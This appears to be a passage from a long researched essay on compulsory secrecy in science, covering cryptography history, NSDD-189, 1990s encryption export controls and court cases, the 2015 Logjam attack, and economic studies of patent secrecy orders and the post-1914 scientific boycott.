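| The key exchange | 1974, Malcolm Williamson, GCHQ | 1976, Diffie and Hellman | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier, IBM and the NSA | 1990, Eli Biham and Shamir | At least 16 years |

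The NSA's historians put the lag for RSA at five years, which fits better if one counts from the 1978 journal article. They also write that the agency still considered the method secret when Rivest and his colleagues published it.

Duplication wasted very little effort here, since only a few people on each side worked on these problems. The delay in public use of the results matters more. For public-key methods, it was a few years at most, and probably less in practice, because computers in the early 1970s were too slow to make much use of them. Even GCHQ did not put the idea into service for years. The academics also went further than GCHQ, whose secret work had apparently concentrated on keeping messages private. In *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article for the NSA's own history centre, Bomgardner credits Diffie and Hellman with also introducing digital signatures, and calls these and public-key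 methods the foundation of most security protocols in regular use.

Differential cryptanalysis is a better example of successful secrecy. An attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the differences pass through the cipher, which can reveal the key. IBM's designers found the method while working on DES and altered the cipher's tables to resist it. They learned that the NSA already knew about the method and kept it secret at the agency's request. When Biham and Shamir published the method, they broke several other ciphers with it, but DES was much more resistant. Their best attack on the full cipher needed about 140 trillion messages chosen by the attacker.

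The NSA had strengthened the part of DES that academics suspected it of sabotaging, but it could not prove this without revealing the attack, differential cryptanalysis. Knowing the attack probably helped the agency read foreign traffic for some of the 16 years it stayed secret, though the NSA has not disclosed how much. The secrecy also harmed civilian designers. In 1987 the Japanese telephone company NTT published a cipher called FEAL, which proved very weak against the attack. Its designers could have avoided this weakness if they had known what IBM knew in 1974.

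The two cases also suggest that the time needed for independent rediscovery varies. Academics found public-key cryptography within a few years of taking up the subject, because they were trying to solve an obvious problem. They took some fifteen years to find the attack that had shaped DES, although its full design had been available to them since the mid-1970s.

### The Corson report and NSDD-189

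Mitchel Wallerstein's study was an appendix to *Scientific Communication and National Security*, a 1982 report by a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Reagan administration officials believed the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology through open research, and the panel had to advise whether universities needed tighter controls.

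Mitchel Wallerstein thought cryptography had unusual advantages for government review of papers, although it was an obvious model for other sciences. The field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another. The NSA used cryptography itself, so its reviewers understood the papers, and they rarely found one that troubled them. In most sciences, the government would have to judge far more papers with much less expertise.

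The panel found that the Soviet Union had obtained a great deal of American technology, but little of it from universities and open science. According to the National Research Council's summary, it also concluded that a policy of "security through secrecy" would discourage research and eventually weaken American technology enough to harm national security. The panel wanted most university research to stay free of restrictions. For a small grey area of sensitive but unclassified work, it accepted limited restrictions, such as letting the funding agency comment on papers before publication.

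President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) on September 21, 1985. It cited the panel's findings but set a simpler rule. If national security required control over federally funded fundamental research at universities, "the mechanism for control" was to be classification. The government could not otherwise restrict the conduct or reporting of such research unless a statute provided for it. The directive defined fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share.

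Under this rule, an agency that thought a project dangerous had to classify it, which required paperwork and a justification. It could not rely on vague warnings or special clauses in a grant. This gave researchers a much clearer idea of whether their work was restricted.

However, the directive's exception for statutes was important to cryptographers because the patent secrecy law and the arms-export law were both statutes. The directive would not have prevented the orders against Davida and Nicolai, or the export rules on encryption software that researchers challenged in court in the 1990s. It also covered only federally funded research.

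### The directive's standing in 2026

NSDD-189 remained in force in March 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026). The export rules for goods with both civilian and military uses follow the same principle. They exempt technology that arises from fundamental research and is intended for publication, so a university can normally share such work with foreign students and colleagues without a licence. The exemption does not apply if the researchers have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons, so a university that lets a sponsor limit publication on those grounds may need a licence to discuss the work with some of its own students.

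Since 2021 the government has also tightened its rules on who can take part in open research. Congress barred the Defense Department from funding fundamental research in collaboration with universities on an official list or their employees. Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026) describes a list of 130 institutions, most of them Chinese, and reports that Congress has extended the ban to fiscal 2026 funds. In January 2026 the Defense Department, now calling itself the Department of War, also stopped fundamental research awards to listed Chinese military companies.

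Other agencies have moved in the same direction. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* that the NSF, which had resisted the NSA in the 1970s, decided in July to replace case-by-case approval with a full ban on work with restricted institutions and their employees. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), released in August, says that American research "remains open" while calling for automated vetting of proposals and, where appropriate, continuous monitoring of funded projects.

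These measures do not openly contradict NSDD-189. They limit collaboration but leave researchers free to publish, and Congress's ban falls under the directive's exception for statutes. The NSF's ban is harder to reconcile with the directive's rule against restricting the conduct of unclassified research, unless it is also based on a statute. The foundation could say it is only choosing what to fund, but a scientist who depends on its grants would still have to end the collaboration.

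On August 17 the Pentagon gave 30 universities two weeks to audit their foreign collaborations and end problematic ones, or risk losing federal research money. The American Council on Education, which had brokered the agreement between Inman and the cryptographers, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026) reported that by October universities were cutting foreign research ties to comply.

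## Encryption export controls in the 1990s and their effects on research and software

Of the statutes NSDD-189 left untouched, the arms-export law mattered most to cryptographers. The NSA had failed to get legal control over what academics published, but Diffie and Landau write that officials soon realised they could still control which encryption people used. American companies dominated the world software market and had to export to compete, so limiting exports could work almost as well as limiting use.

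### Forty bits

The State Department kept encryption on the United States Munitions List, alongside weapons. Exporters needed individual licences that named the product and the customer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the NSA advised on these licences, and courts could not review a decision to call something a munition. Officials also did not have to consider whether foreigners could get the same product elsewhere, as the Commerce Department did for "dual-use" exports (goods with both civilian and military uses).

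This procedure was badly suited to software. Approval took weeks or months, and a company that sold through distributors often didn't know who its final customers were. In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, agreed on a shortcut. Products that used either of two RSA ciphers could get quick approval if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. Products with longer keys remained hard to export, although the State Department allowed some software with 56-bit DES to go to financial institutions and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies.

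A 40-bit cipher has 2⁴⁰ possible keys, about 1.1 trillion, and an attacker who knows no better method has to try them until one works. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer in 1992 could have tried them all in about a month. The table extends their estimate to longer keys and to an attacker whose equipment is a million times faster.

| Key length | Possible keys | Personal computer of 1992 | A million times faster |
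|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1 month | under 3 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | about 5,500 years | about 2 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ years | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ years |

Businesses disliked the 40-bit limit on keys because a key that short could not protect their plans or personnel records for long. Intelligence agencies must also have disliked it. Their equipment has only a fraction of a second to select which intercepted messages to record, and it can't do this without decrypting them first. Diffie and Landau argue that 40-bit encryption would have seriously obstructed this sorting if even a few per cent of the world's messages had used it.

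### From munition to retail product

The Clinton administration first tried to allow stronger encryption while keeping a way to read it. In April 1993 it announced a standard for encrypted telephones based on the Clipper chip. Clipper used a secret 80-bit cipher, and federal agencies would hold copies of the keys. The National Research Council reports that nearly all written comments opposed the proposal. The government adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard in February 1994, but few people bought it.

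In October 1996 the administration applied a similar idea to exports. It moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's control and let companies export products with keys of any length if they had "key recovery", which gives someone other than the user a way to obtain the key. Companies that promised to develop key recovery within two years could meanwhile export 56-bit products without it. Little else changed. The State Department's licensing staff moved to Commerce with the work, the Justice Department gained a vote on policy, and officials still did not have to consider what was available abroad.

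The government dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products in September 1998, before the two years were up. By then customers wanted 128-bit keys, since strong ciphers seemed to need no more computing power than weak ones. Congress was also pressing for change. A House bill to relax the controls had 258 co-sponsors by 1999, and five committees had approved versions of it, although two of these would have kept strict controls. On September 16, 1999, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would relax the rules itself. This gave companies much of what they wanted without a law that would have bound later officials.

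The new rules took effect on January 14, 2000. After a technical review, companies could export encryption of any strength to private customers anywhere except seven countries that the United States regarded as supporters of terrorism. They could also sell mass-market products to foreign governments outside those seven. Authors could post publicly available source code (the program text that programmers write) without a licence if they notified the government. The *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) from the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department office that issued the licences, says the government could still review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and military organisations. The government loosened the rules again in October 2000 for exports to 23 countries, after the European Union decided to end most of its own controls.

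### The same code on paper and on disk

The government required a licence to export encryption source code on a disk or over the Internet, but not to export the same code printed in a book. This distinction mattered in a criminal investigation and three lawsuits.

A federal grand jury in San Jose spent more than a year investigating Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography. He had written an email encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), whose keys were far longer than the export rules allowed. The grand jury dropped the investigation without explanation, and no court ever decided whether he had broken the law. MIT Press also published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface designed for scanners, and the government did not try to stop it. Diffie and Landau suggest that this is why the investigation ended. Prosecuting someone for distributing a text that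 anyone could legally mail abroad and scan would have been awkward, but they offer no direct evidence that the grand jury reasoned this way.

The State Department let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a book containing source code for several ciphers but not a diskette containing the same code. Karn sued. A district court in Washington declined to review the department's decision to classify the diskette as a munition, and it rejected his claim that the export refusal violated his freedom of speech. The court reasoned that the government was restricting the diskette because it made encryption easier for foreign intelligence targets, not because of the ideas the code expressed. Karn also argued that the ciphers were already widely available abroad, but the court treated this as a foreign policy dispute and declined to settle it.

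After the Commerce Department took over and also refused him a licence, the court ordered a hearing on the narrower question of whether the diskette was materially more useful than the printed pages for producing a working encryption system. The hearing was still pending in January 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The longest case involved Daniel Bernstein, who heard as an undergraduate in about 1990 that the government controlled software for hiding messages but let people export cryptographic hash functions. A hash function turns a message into a short fingerprint that can help the recipient detect tampering. In his sworn *Declaration of Daniel J. Bernstein* (2002), he recalls thinking the distinction was silly because both rely on the same techniques. To prove it, he wrote Snuffle, a short program that turned an exportable hash function into a cipher, and a paper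 explaining it.

In June 1992 Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the government for permission to publish Snuffle so that other academics could discuss it. The State Department refused in August. The following July he made five separate requests, covering his short academic paper, the program that scrambled messages, the program that unscrambled them and two sets of instructions in English. In October 1993 the department declared all five to be munitions. He sued in February 1995, and that June, more than 20 months after declaring the paper a munition, the government said it did not appear to be controlled after all.

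A district court in California ruled that source code was speech and that the State Department's licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. It later ruled the same way on the Commerce Department's rules. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit appeals panel agreed, two to one. The majority held that the government could license speech only if officials had to decide within a fixed time, a court could review their decision quickly, and the government had to go to court to justify any restriction. The encryption rules met none of these conditions. The dissenting judge argued that most people use source code to protect their communications, not to express ideas, and that scholars could still publish it in print.

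The panel's ruling never became binding. Government lawyers asked for a rehearing in June (Ogden, Mueller and Letter, 1999, *Petition for Panel Hearing and Rehearing En Banc*). On September 30, Chief Judge Procter Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, ordered a larger panel to rehear the case and withdrew the earlier opinion. Before that hearing, the government issued its new rules, and the appeals court sent the case back. Officials told Bernstein in February 2000 that he could post his source code on his website. He also challenged the new rules, but according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, the district court ruled for the government on July 28, 2003. It held that he lacked standing, which generally means that the plaintiff has not shown an injury the court can remedy.

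Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, taught a course on computers and the law and wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs were subject to the controls. It let him export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but said he might need a licence for an electronic version. A district judge ruled against him in July 1998, reasoning that source code was more functional than expressive. The ACLU's *In Legal First, Federal Appeals Court is Unanimous* reports that the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals unanimously reversed that decision in April 2000.

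In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code even though code also makes a computer do something. It did not decide whether the export rules were unconstitutional, and said national security could outweigh free speech in some cases. It reversed the ruling against Junger and sent the case back so that the district court could consider the new rules.

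The government thus avoided a binding appeals ruling on its encryption licences, much as it had avoided one on the born secret doctrine when it dropped the Progressive case. Diffie and Landau think it feared that the Supreme Court would strike the controls down. The new rules may well have been more a concession to industry than a legal manoeuvre, since officials were already under pressure from Congress. Researchers got most of the freedom they wanted, but through a regulation that a later administration could change.

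### What researchers could not share

Bernstein's declaration describes in unusual detail how the controls restricted one researcher's work. In 1997 he wrote an introduction to cryptography as a set of web pages for his students at the University of Illinois at Chicago. During the lawsuit, he reached an agreement with the government that let him give the pages to the class but not to the public. He later expanded them to answer questions from sci.crypt, an Internet discussion group, but still had not published them in 2002. He also avoided answering questions in the group unless the person asking was clearly in the United States. The controls covered help as well as software. The *Easy Guide to Encryption Export Controls*, which explains the rules in force before September 1999, lists technical assistance as a form of controlled technology.

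Much of the declaration concerns the milder rules that followed in January 2000, which let Bernstein share new encryption code with a foreigner if he notified the government by the time he shared it. This was easy when posting a finished program but impractical when two people were working together at a screen and changing the code every few minutes. In October 2001, he worked on an experimental cipher while travelling by train to a conference in Canada. While talking to Robert Harley, a colleague he believed was Irish, he realised that Harley could probably help him improve the cipher. Bernstein didn't show him the code because he had no Internet connection through which to notify the government.

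The rules were also unclear about which programs they covered. Mathematicians use a calculation called the discrete Fourier transform in image processing and the study of earthquakes, but it can also speed up the multiplication of large numbers, which some ciphers need. Bernstein could not tell whether the government would consider it an "encryption function". He estimated that he had spent more than 500 hours trying to work out what officials wanted to see, and he decided not to start some other work.

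Bernstein's claims need some caution because he was suing the government and described the literal meaning of the rules, which may have been stricter than their legal effect. He knew that many of his foreign colleagues ignored the rules, and Diffie and Landau say most researchers did the same. He still won federal research grants, lectured in several countries and received tenure in 2001. But he lost chances to teach the public, work informally with foreigners and publish code, and a more timid researcher in a weaker position might have lost more.

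The effect on foreign students is harder to establish. Junger worried that he might not be allowed to accept them in his computer law class, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. His fear was reasonable, because teaching them could count as a deemed export, but it is not evidence of how many students universities turned away or how many chose another subject. Companies had a similar problem until September 1999, when the administration announced that foreign nationals would no longer need licences to work on encryption for American firms.

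The National Research Council published the fullest review of the policy in 1996. At the request of Congress, it had convened 16 experts under Kenneth Dam, a former deputy secretary of state, and 13 of them received security clearances. The panel concluded that the advantages of wider use of cryptography outweighed the disadvantages, although many critics of the controls had expected it to support the government because so many members had worked for it. It recommended that the government relax export controls gradually without abolishing them, and that products using DES "should be easily exportable".

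The panel's conclusion carries weight because most members had access to the secret evidence, which officials often said would change the critics' minds. But the panel was mainly concerned with the security of businesses and the public, so its conclusion is of little use for judging harm to research. Its finding of no long-term chilling effect covered only the NSA's voluntary review of papers, not the export rules.

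Academic cryptography nevertheless kept growing. During the 1990s, cryptographers published strong new ciphers, including IDEA in Switzerland, CAST-128 in Canada and MISTY in Japan. In the United States, Bruce Schneier published Blowfish in 1993, with keys of up to 448 bits, and Ronald Rivest published RC5, with keys of up to 2,040 bits. A company would have needed special permission to export a program that used such keys, but Schneier and Rivest could describe the ciphers in print.

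In 1997 the US government began an open process to replace DES, and cryptographers from around the world took part. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael, a cipher designed by two Belgians. The field might have grown faster without the controls, especially in the United States, but there is no comparable country without controls to test this against. The growth that did occur suggests that the rules interfered much less with theory than with working software.

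### Software written elsewhere

A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, according to Diffie and Landau. It could make a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else, but this was expensive, and the two versions usually had to work together. Selling both would also have shown foreign customers that theirs was inferior. Many companies therefore had good reason to sell products with weak encryption everywhere, or with none. The export controls thus made strong encryption harder for Americans to obtain, even though no law restricted the use of encryption inside the United States.

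Foreign companies took advantage of the American export controls. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used strong ciphers with keys longer than those of DES. Britain made the most products, followed by Germany and Canada. The researchers also obtained some foreign products and found them about as good as American ones on average.

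Brokat, a German company that hardly existed in 1994, entered the Internet banking business by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American web browsers. By 1998 it had 250 employees and half of the European market, according to a government advisory panel that Hoffman and colleagues quote. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, so the export controls had also helped it sell other kinds of software. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a product that routed the traffic of 40-bit American browsers through its own 128-bit encryption.

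However, the survey does not establish how much of this growth the controls caused. Foreign firms would have entered such a fast-growing market even if the United States had imposed no controls. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned for looser controls, paid for part of the research. The researchers found most of the new products by searching the web, so their count could rise partly because more companies had websites. They also counted products without measuring sales, so a program with a few dozen users counted as much as a best-seller. In December 1997, the survey had listed 963 American products, more than all other countries combined.

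The survey also contains little information about American firms moving their development abroad. Entrust, one of its main examples, was a spin-off from a Canadian company that developed its products in Canada and exported them from there. The evidence that new work took place abroad is stronger than the evidence that existing American teams moved there. The result was similar for customers. American government agencies were among the customers of Data Fellows, a Finnish company that sold strong encryption.

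The controls gave open-source programmers, who publish their source code for anyone to use and improve, a direct reason to work without Americans. Foreign programmers could add encryption to an American program that had none and distribute the result. An American who helped them could break the rules on technical assistance, even if the foreigners wrote every line. *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)* (Hecker, 2000) is a guide written largely to explain how the controls limited American participation in such projects. Projects that avoided American contributors lost people who might have found mistakes in the code, and the Americans lost a chance to learn from the work.

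Some software had less encryption because of the controls. Bernstein wrote qmail, a program that delivers email, and estimated in October 2001 that nearly a million computers were using it. He wanted to add cryptographic components to qmail and several of his other programs. He held back, even though the government had lifted most of its licensing requirements, because complying with the remaining rules would have meant reviewing each change from the government's point of view.

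### The government's case

Export controls could be useful to officials even if some foreigners obtained strong encryption, because slowing its mass deployment would keep more messages readable to the NSA and to police with a court order. A popular product could encrypt the messages of millions of people who had never thought about ciphers, while a printed paper could teach a specialist how a cipher worked. President Clinton's 1996 order transferring the controls to the Commerce Department said the government was controlling encryption software because of what it could do, not because of any information it might convey.

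Strong encryption was available abroad, but that did not by itself prove that the export controls had failed. A determined spy could buy a Swiss product or download PGP, but most people used whatever came with their computer. In 1996, a joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that American software still dominated world markets. It also acknowledged that the controls might have discouraged American companies from improving their security, and that customers, who could not easily judge a cipher's strength, sometimes chose foreign products because of their labels.

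Diffie and Landau were among the policy's best-known critics, but they grant that it worked for 40 of its 50 years. They wrote in 2000 that encryption still protected only a "minuscule" fraction of the world's communications. Export controls slowed its adoption, but they were not the only cause. Encryption was also difficult to build into a communications system, and a company got little benefit from it until most of the people it dealt with had it too. The intelligence gained from the policy might have been very valuable, but the government has not published enough for outsiders to weigh it against the harm to people whose messages went unprotected.

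The case for export controls weakened as more of ordinary life moved onto the Internet. Banks and shops needed encryption, and open-source software had no single manufacturer for the government to license. The armed forces also wanted to save money by buying commercial software, but companies would not build strong encryption into products they could not also sell abroad. Diffie and Landau add that the key recovery plans had come to suit the police better than the intelligence agencies, which became less willing to defend them. Officials could reasonably claim that the controls had delayed the spread of strong encryption, but by the late 1990s they were delaying it less and their drawbacks were growing.

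### Export-grade encryption in 2015

Some of the harm from export controls appeared long after the rules had changed. In the 1990s the designers of the protocol that secures web traffic, now called Transport Layer Security (TLS), included deliberately weak "export-grade" options so that American software could comply with the controls. One was a version of the Diffie-Hellman key exchange with a prime number of no more than 512 bits. Public-key methods need much longer keys than ordinary ciphers, so 512 bits is weaker than it sounds. Diffie and Landau treat a 64-bit key in an ordinary cipher as roughly equivalent to a 650-bit key in a public-key one. The export options had little use after 2000, but many website operators never switched them off.

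In 2015 researchers showed how to exploit them with an attack called Logjam. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, describe an attacker who can intercept and change messages between a browser and a website. Modern browsers never ask for export-grade encryption, so the attacker has to trick one into using it:

1. The browser sends the website a list of the encryption methods it supports. The attacker replaces this with a request for export-grade Diffie-Hellman.
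2. The website agrees. It sends back a 512-bit prime and its half of the key exchange, with a digital signature to prove that they are genuine.
3. The signature covers the numbers but not the name of the chosen method. The attacker can therefore relabel the reply as ordinary Diffie-Hellman, and the browser accepts it.
4. The attacker works out the website's secret number and uses it to calculate the key that the browser will use.
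5. With this key, the attacker forges the message that should confirm that nobody has tampered with the negotiation. The browser shows a secure connection, but the attacker can read and change what passes over it.

The fourth step would take too long to do entirely during a live connection, but most of the work depends only on the prime and can be done in advance. Thousands of websites used the same primes, so this work could be reused. In the earlier example with Alice and Bob, an eavesdropper could have made a table of the powers of 5 for the prime 23 and then looked up any secret number immediately. Adrian and colleagues did comparable preparation for the two most common 512-bit primes, which took about a week for each. They could then recover a secret number in about 70 seconds, and they found ways to keep some browsers waiting that long.

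In March 2015 the researchers who discovered the Logjam attack scanned the million most popular web domains and found about 539,000 sites that offered encrypted connections. Roughly 45,000 of these (8.4 per cent) still accepted export-grade Diffie-Hellman, and 92 per cent of the vulnerable sites used one of the two primes for which the researchers had done the computation in advance. The scan measured how many sites were vulnerable, not how many had been attacked. FREAK, another attack disclosed that year, also forced connections down to export-grade encryption, but it relied on mistakes in particular programs, whereas Logjam exploited the design of TLS.

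The export controls were not the only cause. The designers of TLS could have made the signature cover the chosen method, and website operators had 15 years to remove the old options. But without the controls, there would have been no reason to build the weak version. Browser makers responded to Logjam by rejecting short primes. Until they did, an American with an up-to-date browser could be as vulnerable as a foreign customer of the 1990s, and the attacker could be a foreign intelligence service as well as the NSA.

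## What economists have measured about compulsory secrecy

Daniel Bernstein could name the programs that export rules had kept him from releasing, but nobody can list all the work withheld across a whole field. Economists have instead compared inventions or scientists that secrecy or war cut off with similar ones that were cut off for less time. Three such studies cover American patents in the Second World War, American patents of the 1980s and 1990s, and academic science after 1914.

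### The wartime patent orders

In July 1940 Congress let the US Patent Office keep an application secret for as long as its disclosure might harm public safety or defence. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, reconstructed how the office used this power. Examiners forwarded anything that seemed relevant to the war to reviewers from up to four agencies. If any reviewer recommended secrecy, the inventor received a standard letter forbidding disclosure. He could offer the invention to the government but had no right of appeal.

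By mid-June 1945 the U.S. Patent Office had issued 11,182 secrecy orders, roughly one for every 25 patent applications. They covered fields including radar, cryptography, synthetic rubber and fuel refining. On November 30, 1945, the office lifted nearly all of them at once. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, most of them on nuclear energy.

The mass release is useful to economists because it made the length of secrecy depend largely on when an inventor happened to apply. Secrecy orders delayed patents by about two and a half years on average for applications from 1940, but caused no measurable delay for those from 1945.

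Economists often judge a patent's influence by its citations, meaning the later patents that list it as related earlier work. The secret patents eventually received about two and a half more citations than ordinary patents of the same type and year, against an average of 4.6. Officials had picked out the more important inventions to keep secret, so this gap does not show that secrecy made inventions more influential. Gross therefore compared the gap early in the war with the gap at the end.

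The table illustrates this with invented numbers close to his results. Each year has 100 secret patents and 100 that reviewers considered for secrecy but let through.

| Year of application | Let through, later cited | Secret, later cited | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 86 | 80 | −6 |
| 1945 | 84 | 91 | +7 |

1. Secrecy hardly delayed the 1945 patents, so their lead of 7 mostly reflects the officials' choice of better inventions.
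2. If officials chose in the same way in 1940, the secret patents of that year should also have led by 7, which means that 93 of them should have been cited.
3. Only 80 were. The missing 13 are the estimated effect of the longer secrecy.

Gross's estimate was also about 13 percentage points. About 86 per cent of all the patents in this comparison were later cited, so he described the secret patents of 1945 as nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited than those of 1940. The 1945 patents received about 1.65 times as many citations as the 1940 patents.

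The method depends on officials having kept the same standards throughout the war. Gross found no sign in their correspondence that the standards changed. But the share of reviewed secrecy requests that they approved rose from about 25 per cent in 1941 to 40 per cent in 1945. If the rise means that officials became less selective, the later secret patents were less important on average, and Gross has underestimated the harm.

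A bigger reservation is that the effect appears only among patent owners who had no contract with the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the agency that organised much of the wartime research. Gross found no effect among OSRD contractors, or among all patent owners together. He points out that contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers. This could plausibly explain the difference between the two groups, which is statistically significant. Still, quoting the 15 per cent figure as the effect of the whole programme overstates what he found.

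The loss also seems to have been temporary. Patents kept secret for less time were more likely to be cited by inventions that followed three or four years later, but the difference then faded. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions, but that inventors did not permanently forget the secret ones. He could not observe what happened while the orders were in force, because the Patent Office did not print citations until 1947.

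### Firms, products and print

Secrecy orders also seem to have pushed firms out of the affected fields. Gross compared how likely each patent owner was to patent in a field before and after the war. After allowing for prewar records, he estimated that an owner whose wartime applications in a field were all secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in 1946–1950 than one with almost no secret applications. The estimate would be about 13 points for an owner with half its applications secret. The effect was larger for owners without OSRD contracts (40 points) and for those with fewer than 20 prewar patents (67 points). Across all owners, it was still about 25 points in the late 1950s.

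These figures are consistent with a chilling effect, but they may overstate it for small firms. A firm that applied for only one patent during the war and had it made secret counts as fully affected, and some firms that patented so little would have stopped anyway. Gross also can't be certain that firms invented less, since they may have kept more inventions to themselves. He thinks they did cut research, because otherwise large firms would have reacted more strongly than small ones.

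To see whether secrecy delayed products, he studied Du Pont, the chemical company with the most secrecy orders. He collected 572 new chemical terms from the titles of wartime patents and searched for them in five of the company's catalogues. About 10 per cent of the terms from patents that had never gone to review appeared in a typical edition. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. This suggests that secrecy delayed products by a few years at one company. Customers may have lost less than Du Pont did, because other firms could have been selling substitutes.

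Gross also found good evidence that the orders kept inventions out of print. He tracked how often new words from the titles of secret and ordinary patents appeared in other patents and in Google's collection of scanned books. Before 1945, words from secret patents were no more common, relative to their earlier use, than words from ordinary patents. In 1945 their use rose sharply, and it stayed higher for at least ten years. The orders may not account for the whole effect, because the government also relaxed its other secrecy rules at the end of the war and many scientists were free to write again. This method also doesn't measure what spies obtained.

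The study does not measure nuclear secrecy. Gross left out the Manhattan Project's patents because officials had exempted them from the mass release, so they stayed secret much longer than the others and did not fit his comparison. Yet nuclear technology was the most heavily restricted field, with secrecy orders on about three-quarters of the applications from 1939 to 1945 that eventually became patents. Cryptography came second, with 45 per cent. Gross's main estimates include cryptographic patents but combine them with those from the other fields.

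### Secrecy orders in peacetime

The wartime results might not apply in peacetime, when fewer scientists work for the military. De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied orders under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which is still in force. They found 2,542 patents, filed between 1982 and 2000, that the government had kept secret and later released.

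Inventors can't cite a patent they aren't allowed to see, so the researchers studied the published patents that the secret inventions had built on. Suppose a secret radar invention improves on a published antenna. If other engineers could have learned from the radar invention, its secrecy should reduce the number of later inventions based on the antenna. The researchers compared each patent that a secret invention had built on with others that had led to published inventions. The matched patents came from the same year and technical class, and had received the same number of citations by the time the secrecy order began.

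They concentrated on orders that lasted at least three years because short orders changed little. The Patent Office did not then publish applications until it granted the patent, which typically took about two years. The three-year minimum left 505 patents connected with secret inventions and 1,244 for comparison.

During the secrecy period, patents in the first group received about 1.35 fewer citations than those in the second. The researchers reported this as a 41 per cent loss, relative to the whole-sample average of 3.31. The estimated loss was 29 per cent with a statistical model better suited to small counts, and the range is a fairer summary than the larger figure alone. The gap widened after the orders ended, reaching about 2.5 citations five years after publication. This fits Gross's finding of a missing generation, although five years is too short to tell whether the two groups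 eventually converged.

Several checks support the result. Orders shorter than a year had no detectable effect, which makes it less likely that officials had chosen lines of research that were about to decline. The researchers also counted later patents with similar wording, whether or not they cited the earlier ones, and again found fewer. The drop was larger among organisations with no Defense Department research contracts, so it cannot be entirely due to defence firms switching from patents to secrecy.

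The researchers also found no clear loss among inventors within 500 kilometres of the earlier patent's owner, but a substantial one among those farther away. Nearby inventors can hear about new work in conversation, while distant ones depend more on written sources. However, a secrecy order forbids both written and spoken disclosure, and the researchers could not separate the effect of the missing document from that of the missing talks, articles and trade shows.

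Economists have also studied the opposite case, a law that reduced secrecy. In *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers*, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2018) examined a rule requiring the Patent Office to publish applications filed from November 29, 2000 after 18 months, which shortened their secrecy by about two years on average. According to de Rassenfosse and colleagues, two studies of this change found that considerably more information flowed from patents afterwards. The rule changed only when applications were published, whereas a secrecy order also withholds the patent itself, so the inventor cannot disclose the invention and lacks the protection that would make disclosure safe.

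### Science divided after 1914

Neither study of secrecy orders counts papers, which are the main output of academic researchers. The best evidence on papers comes from the First World War, when Allied scientists lost contact with those in Germany, Austria-Hungary and their allies. Allied scientists then boycotted their former enemies until 1926. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the effect on research.

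Economists first measured how badly the First World War had disrupted scientific communication. Harvard librarians stamped each journal when it arrived, which made it possible to calculate delivery times. A leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war, about 500 in 1917, and still 100 in the early 1920s. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918.

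After 1914, the share of citations that went to recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85 per cent, relative to citations of research from home. Scientists went on citing the enemy's prewar papers much as before, so the simplest explanation is that they had not seen the new ones, rather than that they refused to cite them out of hostility. The two sides' papers also became less similar, judging by the words in their titles.

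To measure the effect on output, Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had depended on enemy research to different degrees. American biochemists had relied heavily on German research, and almost a third of their prewar citations to the most influential work were to research from the enemy side. American biologists had depended more on work done at home. Both groups lived through the same war in the same country, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the loss of foreign research. The estimates imply that biochemists' output in leading journals fell by about 30 per cent relative to biologists'.

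Scientists who had relied on the enemy's best work also produced less research that earned Nobel Prize nominations and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents. The loss was at least twice as large for those who had relied on the most-cited 1 per cent of papers as for those who had relied on the top 3 per cent. The number of papers published fell most among the most productive scientists.

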